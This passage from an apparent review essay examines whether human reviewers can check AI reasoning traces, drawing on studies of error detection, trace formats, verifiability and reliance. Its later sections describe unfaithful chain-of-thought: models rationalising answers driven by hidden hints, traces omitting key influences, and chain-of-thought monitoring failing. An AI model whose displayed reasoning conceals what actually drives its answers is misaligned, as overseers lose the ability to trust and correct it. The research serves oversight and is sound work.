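People who agreed more strongly with the verdict tended to report fewer errors (correlation −0.29). Park and colleagues point out that this doesn't show agreement makes people less attentive. Participants answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have lowered their agreement.

Comparing the two kinds of verdict gives better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned which kind they saw. When the verdict matched the label, they reported each type of error 17 to 27 points less often, but they also reported errors in sound reasoning 23 points less often. Seeing a verdict they accepted seems mainly to have made them less ready to object to anything, with little sign that it made them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Some of the reports of errors in "sound" reasoning may also have been justified,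 since readers have some reason to doubt an argument that leads to a moral verdict most people reject.

The last column matters most to anyone who relies on reviewers as a safeguard, because it covers the cases where the answer was wrong by the test set's standard. In those cases, just over half the participants reported no error when the trace omitted a premise.

The researchers also varied the tone by swapping a few words, using terms such as "might" and "seems" in hedged traces and "definitely" and "without doubt" in confident ones. Participants reported an error in 50.4 per cent of hedged traces, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. Park and colleagues say that confident wording suppressed detection. However, these averages agree with the paper's other results only if they include traces without errors, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Part of the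 drop could therefore be a welcome fall in false alarms, but probably not all of it, since the effect was largest for omissions.

Average trust was 2.70 out of 7 with both neutral and confident wording. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, a fact-checking experiment by Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), signs of certainty did raise trust, and they made people more likely to adopt the system's advice. Asking people whether they trust a trace would have revealed the effect of tone in the fact-checking experiment but not in the other one.

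### How common are omissions in real traces?

Reviewers' difficulty with omissions matters more if models often leave premises out. Park and colleagues collected traces from six models on 200 scenarios and had GPT-5.2 label the errors. Omissions were the most common type of error for every model.

Suppose 60 per cent of real errors were omissions, 20 per cent contradictions and 20 per cent inventions. Participants with the detection rates above would then report about 51 per cent of the errors, compared with 58 per cent if the three types were equally common. About three-quarters of the errors they missed would be omissions. In that case, an experiment that plants equal numbers of each type would overestimate the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

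However, the evidence that omissions are this common is weaker than the paper suggests. Omissions reportedly accounted for roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the traces, but a separate check found errors of any kind in only 23 per cent of GPT-5.2's traces. The two figures are compatible if the first is a share of errors rather than of traces. The labelling method also wrongly reported errors in 20 per cent of traces that people had verified as sound, so 23 per cent is barely more than we would expect if no trace contained errors. Two people who reviewed a sample of the labels reached 92 per cent agreement, which is somewhat reassuring. It remains plausible that models mostly err by leaving things out, but these figures don't establish how often they do so.

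### Six formats for the same problem

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 generate reasoning traces in six formats. People liked the planned traces most but located errors better in plain ones.

| Format | Faulty traces in which people reported a problem | Right step, among those who named a step | False alarms on correct traces | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 people |
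| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 people |
| Several chains with a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | Nobody |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 people |
| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 people |
| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 people |

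Participants reported a problem in more than 90 per cent of faulty traces, whatever the format. One likely reason is that each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. Anyone who had already read a correct version could recognise a wrong one by comparison. An analyst with a single trace can't make that comparison, so these detection rates are probably a poor guide to ordinary review.

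The formats differed in how often people could say where the fault was. If the plain and planned formats were equally good, a gap as large as that between 21 of 22 and 12 of 21 would occur well under 1 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the judgements are independent and does not adjust for this pair standing out among fifteen possible pairs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the figure suggests. The gap in false alarms is only three traces, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 40 per cent of the time.

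A planned trace may be harder to search because it mentions the same operation twice, once as an intention and once as a calculation, and a reader who sees a wrong total could blame either. Lim and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They asked people who named a step to say what was wrong with it. None of the 12 who found the right step in a planned trace chose the right type of error, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it in plain steps.

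Participants' overall preferences were a poor guide to which format worked best, but their answers to a more specific question were a better one. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose subproblems and 10 chose plain steps, the two formats in which people located the most errors. Only five chose the planned format. Developers who want to know which display helps reviewers may learn more by asking about finding errors than about overall usefulness, although a test with planted errors is better than either.

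The experiment tested few people and used short traces, averaging fewer than four steps. The planted errors were wrong calculations or wrong premises, so the experiment did not test whether reviewers notice omissions. For factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats. The figures for plain and planned traces therefore come entirely from arithmetic and logic problems, and any difference between them and the other two formats could be partly due to the questions.

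### When added structure helped

Zhou and colleagues found that more structure improved people's performance. They randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of four formats and gave each person ten solutions to school mathematics problems. One format was ordinary text. The others showed the same reasoning as highlighted steps, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram with arrows connecting the quantities. These three also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour and let people move through the steps with buttons.

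| Format | Correct judgement of the solution | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a participant who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent in the first column, more than any group achieved. The scores for locating the faulty step are more convincing, because a person can't score well by objecting to everything. All three interactive formats produced significantly higher location scores than plain text, and the differences in time weren't significant. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for judgement, location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them, but it reports separate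 results for the tests comparing pairs of formats.

Each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment hardly measures false alarms. The interactive formats might have made people more willing to object, and with so few correct solutions, this would have lowered their accuracy very little.

Zhou and colleagues may disagree with Lim and colleagues because the two teams mean different things by structure. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed its presentation. Lim and colleagues generated each format with a different prompt, so the wording, length and content of the reasoning changed as well. Readers of the planned format had extra text to examine. In the interactive formats, a student who reached "20 × 6 = 110" could see the number of tiles and their size beside the step.

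On this reading, structure helps when it makes a step easier to check and hinders when it adds steps to check. The subproblem format only partly fits this explanation, because people located errors well in it despite its extra questions. Alternatively, the whole benefit may have come from the summary and colours, which the plain format lacked, and none from the diagrams and code. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test plain text with the summary and colours added.

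Detection rates also differed between the plain formats. People located 66 per cent of the errors in Zhou's plain text, while Lim's participants located 21 of 24 (about 88 per cent), a figure that includes participants who noticed nothing. Lim's traces were shorter, and seeing the problem repeatedly must have helped. Sun and colleagues varied how people could reveal the reasoning and found no significant effect of presentation format, but their outcomes included trust and whether people took the advice, which can stay the same while people get better at locating errors.

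### Longer traces and more knowledgeable readers

None of these experiments tested long traces, and the figures can't simply be scaled up. A false-alarm rate of 7.7 per cent on four-step traces corresponds to people wrongly doubting each sound step 2 per cent of the time. At that rate, they would raise at least one false alarm on about 64 per cent of sound 50-step traces. In practice they would probably start skimming, which would reduce false alarms but let more errors through. The students reading plain text took about 12 seconds per step to check school arithmetic. At that pace a 200-step trace would take 40 minutes, and most steps in an intelligence assessment are harder to check than a multiplication.

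Omissions are likely harder to notice in longer traces. A reader who suspects that a four-step argument is missing a premise can reread the whole argument in seconds. In a long trace, the premise may appear many pages earlier, so she has to search for it before concluding that it is missing.

The experiments didn't recruit experts, but Zhou's undergraduates knew all the mathematics they needed, since the problems were meant for children. They still failed to locate a third of the errors in plain text, so knowing the subject was not enough for them. However, they had little at stake and might have read more carefully if a patient's treatment had depended on it.

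Expertise could help or hinder reviewers in noticing omissions. An analyst who has often seen newspapers copy one another will ask whether two reports about a port closure share a source, even if the trace never mentions it. Another, used to reports from separate agents, may assume the two are independent without noticing that the trace omits this premise.

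## What must a reviewer know, or be able to look up, to judge a step?

To judge a step, a reviewer needs a way to check it that takes less effort than redoing the work. Sometimes careful reading is enough. More often she needs a document to compare the step with, knowledge of the subject or of how the system tends to fail, or facts about the case that the system never had. Some steps have no agreed standard of correctness.

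### Checking an answer instead of finding one

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the system's answer. They consider cases where an AI system recommends an answer and a person decides, and ask when the two together do better than either alone. Their argument goes roughly like this:

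1. To do better than the system, the person has to keep its right answers and replace some of its wrong ones.
2. Knowing how often the system is right on average isn't enough, because that only tells her whether to follow it always or never.
3. She has to find out whether this particular answer is right, and an explanation helps if it makes that cheaper than working out the answer herself.
4. Most explanations describe what influenced the system, which usually leaves open whether the answer is right.

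As evidence, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of these, the explanation did not let people verify the system's answer, and people using the system did no better than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and people using the system did better than either alone. In the other three, people using the system also did better than either alone, even though the explanation did not allow verification, but so did people who saw only the system's answers and its confidence in them.

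The pattern is neat, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were public, and they did not measure how much effort checking took.

A bad explanation can also be informative when it doesn't settle the answer. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a speck outside the lung as its reason, a doctor who knows where the lung is has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept this but think it seldom helps. A system can reach a wrong answer for a believable reason. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and then a doctor who rejects the answer makes a mistake. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to make the diagnosis from scratch. The explanation then fails to save her time, though it partly serves a hospital that wants her to catch errors.

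Catching an error also takes less knowledge than correcting it. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with 80 and 50 per cent accuracy on their own. They get help from a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. They follow it in those cases and otherwise rely on themselves:

- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent
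- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent

Avery and Blake both catch every error the system makes, but Blake replaces half of them with errors of his own. Either could flag errors, but an organisation that needs the right answer should hire Avery.

### A maze path, a quotation and a weight

Suppose a system claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path. A reader can check the claim by following the line to see whether it crosses any walls, while solving the maze herself might mean exploring dozens of dead ends. To check the path, she only needs to know what counts as a valid one.

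Even this check works in only one direction. A line that crosses a wall shows that the system has not found a way out, but there may still be one. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them does not show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough, though the reader would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

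A cited document can be almost as easy to check. A system asked where Albert Einstein was born answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives the same town. The reader needs only a reason to trust the source. But highlighting does not work for every question. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a system judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The quotation is accurate, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find that out, which means doing the task the system was given.

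Weighing ambiguous evidence is much harder to check. In the port example, the system gave a newspaper report a likelihood ratio of 3, so the report tripled the odds of a closure. With a link to the article, the analyst can confirm what the newspaper printed, but not whether 3 is the right weight.

She would need a record of similar reports to check that. Suppose the newspaper had predicted a closure before 12 of the last 20 closures, and in 20 of 100 comparable months when none followed. The ratio would be 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and the step would match the record. Few analysts have such a record, and those who do still have to decide which past months are comparable. Without one, the analyst can only make her own estimate, which takes as much work as the original step. If she gets 2 instead of 3, she can't tell which number is wrong.

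### When people bother to check

People may not check a step even when checking is easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, whether to engage with a task or accept the system's answer. If so, they should check more often when an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, and when a right answer is worth more to them.

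Five experiments with 731 online participants tested this using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to say which one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved alone in pilot studies. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the error.

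| Comparison | Difference in acceptance of wrong suggestions | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze: no path, compared with highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium maze: no path, compared with highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Large maze: no path, compared with highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium maze: written directions, compared with highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
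| Large maze: written directions, compared with highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Large maze: bonus of 1 cent, compared with 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

A positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named first. The estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If so, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a large maze were about 5.7 times as high without the path as with it. Someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions without the path would accept about 15 per cent with it.

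The written directions gave the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". They were no better than showing no path, presumably because readers had to trace each word on the maze themselves. A reasoning trace in prose may have the same drawback when its steps refer to evidence that the reader has to find and compare.

The effect of the bonus suggests that some overreliance is reasonable, because checking can take more time than it is worth. If a system is wrong a quarter of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, a check that always leads to the right answer is worth 12.5 cents. If a right answer earns 1 cent, the same check is worth a quarter of a cent. At the participants' base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 12.5 cents covers about 38 seconds of work, and a quarter of a cent covers less than one second.

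In the last experiment, participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze without a path for 100 credits and solving it with a path for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. So they valued an explanation more when it saved them more work.

The evidence that explanations help less with easy tasks is weaker than Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest. They treat the result for small mazes as support for their prediction of no difference, but its interval extends to 2.17 and includes the estimate for large mazes. The path could have helped as much in small mazes as in large ones without the experiment detecting it.

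An exploratory experiment tested how much a clearer display could reduce overreliance. Fifteen participants saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people reject an answer when the error is obvious, but the result is of little use to designers, because a system that could detect the crossing could have discarded the path without a reviewer.

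Mazes also require no specialist knowledge, and the simulated explanations always exposed the error. Before the maze experiments, the team tested the idea on questions about Wikipedia passages by highlighting the text that contained the system's answer. They saw no sign of a large effect and stopped early. They suspect that even five paragraphs were so easy to skim that highlighting saved little effort. That may be right, but an analyst's work is more like checking an answer against a passage than following a line through a maze.

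### What sources and contradictions add

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explaining an answer from the effect of providing sources to check it against. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions that most people can't answer from memory, along with answers from a fictional system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the internet.

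One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The right answer came with the explanation that Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or roughly 48 per cent. A reader can check the division in her head, but she has to know the two population figures already or open a link to check them.

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. None of the four experiments that compared a model's reasoning with its bare answer showed this pattern. Providing sources is not always enough, however. In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, people accepted most of the wrong verdicts even though they had the retrieved passages. Kim and colleagues also cite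 a study of AI search in which people rarely clicked on the links.

People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. Spotting a contradiction takes attention but little knowledge of the subject. For example, in a smaller study by the same team, a ChatGPT response contained the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted them twice. The contradictions in the main experiment occurred naturally, in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. This result is therefore less secure than the one for links.

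In the smaller study, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One question was about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer at first, then found the mistake after checking sources. A Go player could have spotted the error at once. Overall, participants reached the right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. In four other cases they checked sources and still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

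Questioning the model further was less useful. Participants repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19.

### Knowing the subject, the system or the case

It helps to divide the expertise needed to judge a step into knowledge of the subject, the AI system and the particular case.

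Rare blood diseases are a demanding test of subject knowledge because most doctors see only a few cases in their careers. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven from each of four groups: doctors who had recently completed their residency, attending physicians in other specialties, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five real cases three times, first from the admission record alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after seeing the model's reasoning.

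The two less specialised groups improved significantly after seeing the list, while the haematologists did not. They started with higher scores, so they had less room to improve, and a group of seven is too small to rule out a modest gain. Adding the reasoning made no significant difference to the physicians' results.

One plausible explanation for the gains is that recognising a diagnosis takes less knowledge than thinking of it. A doctor who would never have considered a rare disease may see that it fits once it is suggested. Fok and Weld cite similar research on groups. Members need not be able to find a solution themselves for another member to convince them of it, but they must know enough to recognise that it is right.

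When the right diagnosis wasn't on the list, physicians' answers were far more likely to stay the same or get worse. The odds ratio was about 46 after they saw the list and 54 after they also saw the reasoning. Both estimates are extremely imprecise, with intervals from about 6 or 7 to several thousand.

Yu and colleagues mainly show that physicians' gains disappeared when the model was wrong, and that the reasoning did not bring them back. They conclude that wrong output often misleads physicians and that reasoning does not remedy this, but their odds ratios don't establish how often physicians were misled. They counted an answer as improved only if the physician gave the correct diagnosis, which a list without that diagnosis can't supply, and they combined answers that got worse with answers that did not change. Because they pooled all four groups, their analysis can't show whether specialists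 resisted wrong lists better, as the most experienced mammogram readers did with wrong suggestions.

Knowledge of the system is a different kind of expertise. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can go wrong in snow. Experienced photographers know this and override it there, without needing an explanation of the setting the camera chose.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied whether people can learn such patterns for language models. They used two measures to decide which groups of questions are worth warning people about:

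coverage = the model's errors in the group / all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A warning about a group of problems is most useful when the model often gets them wrong and they account for a large share of its errors. The researchers set a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which together covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2 per cent, so a reviewer who learned that pattern perfectly would still get no warning of almost nine in ten of the model's errors. Two older models are too few to establish a trend, but if better models make rarer and more scattered mistakes, reviewers will have fewer patterns to learn.

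The researchers tested the teaching itself by asking 20 people whether they would use a language model for each of 20 exam-style questions, before and after studying descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail. Everyone received the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

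Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60 to 92 per cent for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent for moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the questions. A rule about when to distrust a system can therefore do harm if the reviewer can't tell which cases it covers.

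An earlier study taught people the same descriptions and found that their answers became no more accurate. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know the model is likely to be wrong and still use its answer because she has no better one. Like Blake, she can doubt the answer but can't correct it.

When a system displays its steps, a reviewer who knows how it fails can decide where to look first. For example, if the system always treats reports as independent, the reviewer can start by checking where the reports came from.

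She may also know something about the case that general expertise wouldn't provide. Suppose a harbour official has told her that the port has just booked ships for the whole of next month. A trace that lists its evidence lets her see that this fact is missing. Another port specialist, or the engineer who built the pipeline, would find nothing wrong with the same trace. But she may still not use what she knows. In the hiring experiment, participants agreed with the system more often after reading its reasoning, even when they had information it lacked.

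### Steps with no agreed answer

In research on groups that Fok and Weld cite, psychologists distinguish problems with a demonstrably correct answer, such as a mathematical puzzle, from questions of judgement. A group can reach a consensus on a question of judgement, but no member can prove that the consensus is right. How much weight to give an ambiguous report is usually a question of judgement.

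Knowing the outcome doesn't settle the matter either. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which a system makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. It would be odd to say that the loan officer was right to follow the system in the first case and wrong in the second, since she couldn't tell them apart. They prefer to judge whether following the system was a good policy, given how well the system and the person could be expected to perform. Similarly, a 43 per cent estimate that the port will close isn't wrong just because the port closes.

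Such a step has no answer key, so no one can calculate detection or false-alarm rates for it. But a reviewer can still check the material around the judgement, for example whether the quotation is accurate, the sources are independent and the arithmetic is right. She can also reject a reason that contradicts the evidence, even if she can't say which number should replace 3.

She can then find out whether the disagreement matters by changing the weight and recalculating. With the shared source counted once and prior odds of 0.25, the port estimate comes out as follows:

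| Likelihood ratio of the report | Probability of closure | Wording under ODNI's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | Unlikely |
| 3 | 43% | Unlikely |
| 5 | 56% | Likely |

If one analyst favours 2 and the other favours 3, they can leave their disagreement unresolved as long as the policymaker only needs to know whether closure is likely. If one of them favours 5, they should tell the policymaker that the conclusion depends on how much weight the report deserves.

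An organisation that keeps the system's estimates can also check its judgement over time. If ports close in about 40 per cent of the cases where the system gives a probability near 40 per cent, its weights are probably reasonable on average. If they close in 70 per cent of those cases, the method is flawed, although the record won't show which step in which estimate was wrong.

Asking several analysts to weigh the report separately is a quicker way to see how uncertain the weight is. If their answers range from 1.5 to 6, the system's single figure of 3 looks more precise than the evidence allows. Close agreement is harder to interpret, because analysts with the same training may share a mistaken assumption.

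## Do the displayed steps match what the system computed?

Displayed steps reliably match the computation only when the system has to use them to produce its answer. MYCIN, for example, displayed the rules it had executed. A database query that the system runs also meets this condition, as does a probability that one stage of a pipeline passes to the next. A reasoning trace may not, because nothing in the system's design guarantees that the answer depends on the trace's content.

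If a reviewer finds a fault in a step that the system executes, she can correct it and the system can recalculate its answer, but correcting a sentence in a trace may leave the answer unchanged.

### Correcting one concept in an X-ray reading

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built neural networks whose intermediate steps an expert can read and change. These networks first predict a list of named concepts, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. One network graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

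A simplified version with three concepts, each rated from 0 to 3, shows how a correction works. Suppose the model calculates the grade like this:

grade = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.6 × bone spurs + 0.2 × calcification

1. The model looks at an X-ray and rates narrowing 1, bone spurs 2 and calcification 1.
2. It calculates 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.9, which is close to grade 2.
3. A radiologist sees that the supposed bone spurs are a flaw in the image and changes that rating to 0.
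4. The model recalculates and gets 0.7, which is closer to grade 1.

The weights here are invented, and the real model used a small neural network instead of the sum. The real model was at least as accurate as a comparable network without named concepts. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced its typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

In that test, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's ratings with ones that radiologists had already recorded, always starting with the same concepts. No radiologist took part in the test itself, so it shows how much corrections help but not how often an expert would notice a wrong rating.

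Corrections can also make right answers wrong. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers raised the score of every concept that a photograph's labels marked as present. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent. For every 10,000 photographs, about 750 wrong answers became right and about 220 right answers became wrong.

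*Measuring What Matters* (2026) points out that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people check. In the knee example, changing calcification from 1 to 0 would lower the grade by only 0.2, so a radiologist with little time should look at the bone spurs first.

Someone also has to choose the concepts in advance. This is easier for arthritis, which radiologists already grade by a standard list of signs, than for a port closure. If the port system had "number of independent sources" as a concept, an analyst could change it from 2 to 1 and see the estimate fall from 69 to 43 per cent, but she could not make that correction if the designers had left the concept out. They could compensate for an incomplete list by also connecting the raw input directly to the answer. However, Koh and colleagues note that correcting a concept may then fail to change the answer as it should,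 because the direct connection can carry the same information.

### When a concept score carries hidden information

Even without a direct connection, a concept score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. This can happen when both parts of the model are trained together and the training rewards accurate grades much more than accurate concepts.

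Suppose X-rays from one hospital mostly show mild arthritis. The part of the system that rates concepts might learn to rate bone spurs 1.8 instead of 2.0 on that hospital's images, and the part that calculates the grade might learn to treat 1.8 as a sign of mild disease. A radiologist who sees 1.8 would reasonably read it as "2, moderate spurs" and agree. She would not see that the hospital had affected the grade. If she changed the rating to 2, she would remove the hidden signal and could make the grade less accurate.

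One of Koh and colleagues' models behaved in a way that fits this description. They trained its two parts together and gave very little weight to concept accuracy. Replacing its concept ratings with the true ones slightly increased its error. They concluded that its concepts did not align well with the real ones, but did not test whether the ratings carried extra information.

One remedy is to train the two parts separately. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) explains that the part that predicts the answer then learns from the true concepts, rather than from the other part's estimated probabilities as it does in joint training. It therefore cannot learn a code hidden in the estimates. In the X-ray experiment, separate training produced slightly larger errors before any corrections (0.435 of a grade, compared with 0.418), but the smallest errors once all ten concepts had been corrected.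 An organisation that expects experts to make corrections might accept the slightly larger initial errors.

### Adding a hint and reading the trace

Researchers can't read a language model's computation directly, so they test by experiment whether a trace is faithful. One method is to add a hint to the prompt. For example, a model might answer B to a medical exam question, then switch to C when researchers add a line saying that a professor favours C. If it switches consistently over repeated runs, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. A trace that contains only an argument from the patient's symptoms omits the reason for the switch.

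According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models used their reasoning to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt.

Newer models trained specifically to reason do better on this test. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that when a cue had influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training. R1's traces still left out the influence in about four cases out of ten.

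The rate also depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. The study covers one model and one type of puzzle, and the same model's rate of 59 per cent on exam questions suggests that the high rate for harmful hints doesn't hold generally. It would be reassuring if it did, since harmful hints are the ones likely to cause errors.

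Unfaithful traces also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" both to whether river A is longer than river B and to whether B is longer than A, giving a different argument each time. Each argument could look reasonable to someone who saw only one of the questions. Reasoning models were generally more faithful in this study too, though not entirely.

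Researchers disagree about what the hint test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. One of its checks replaces each trace that failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer then changes, the trace had contributed to the original answer, so it was not a mere invention.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that a reasoning trace can leave out a key influence even when the model needs the trace to reach its answer. If the missing influence caused the error, the reviewer can't find it by reading the trace. Newer models may not be easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

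### Changing a step and watching the answer

Another way to test a trace is to alter it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. They also replaced a sentence with a mistaken one and let the model continue from there.

In one of their algebra problems, the model did use the steps in the trace. The problem states that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and reached the right answer, 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the trace, the model worked out 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

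It didn't do so on every task:

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Different answer after cutting the trace short | Different answer after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| School science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

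The last two columns are approximate averages over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace. On the easier science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer despite these changes. It could answer 96 per cent of them without any trace, so it probably didn't need one.

Lanham and colleagues caution that an answer fixed in advance doesn't make the trace unfaithful, since a model could settle on an answer and then describe its reasons accurately. They also tested whether traces improve accuracy in ways a reader can't see. The benefit didn't seem to come from extra computing time, since replacing the text with dots brought no gain in accuracy, or from a code hidden in the phrasing, since rewording the text made little difference. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

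These results are from 2023, but a similar test on recent models found much the same. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models, on mathematics problems and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18 per cent of the sentences were necessary for the answer. The paper calls such reasoning decorative. Some models trained to reason depended much more on their steps.

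"Decorative" may be too strong a word, because removing a single sentence probably underestimates how much a model uses its reasoning. If a trace for the port estimate lost the line "odds after the first report: 0.75", a capable model could recalculate the figure from the lines around it. The answer would stay the same even though it depended on that figure. If a trace made the same point twice, removing either sentence would also leave the answer unchanged.

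How a developer sets up the reasoning also affects how well the displayed steps match the computation. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared ordinary traces with a method in which the model answers subquestions separately and then combines the answers. Planting a mistake changed the final answer more often with separate subquestions than with an ordinary trace. This makes sense because a model that works on each part separately has fewer chances to settle on the overall answer early. The method also makes the text more like a pipeline, with the separate answers used as inputs to the final one.

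An analyst can run a version of these tests on her own case. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models self-consistent, describes changing whatever is presented as decisive in the trace and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If the trace lists a newspaper report as the deciding evidence for the port estimate, she can remove the report and ask again. If the estimate stays at 69 per cent, something other than the report produced it.

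### Training for checkable answers

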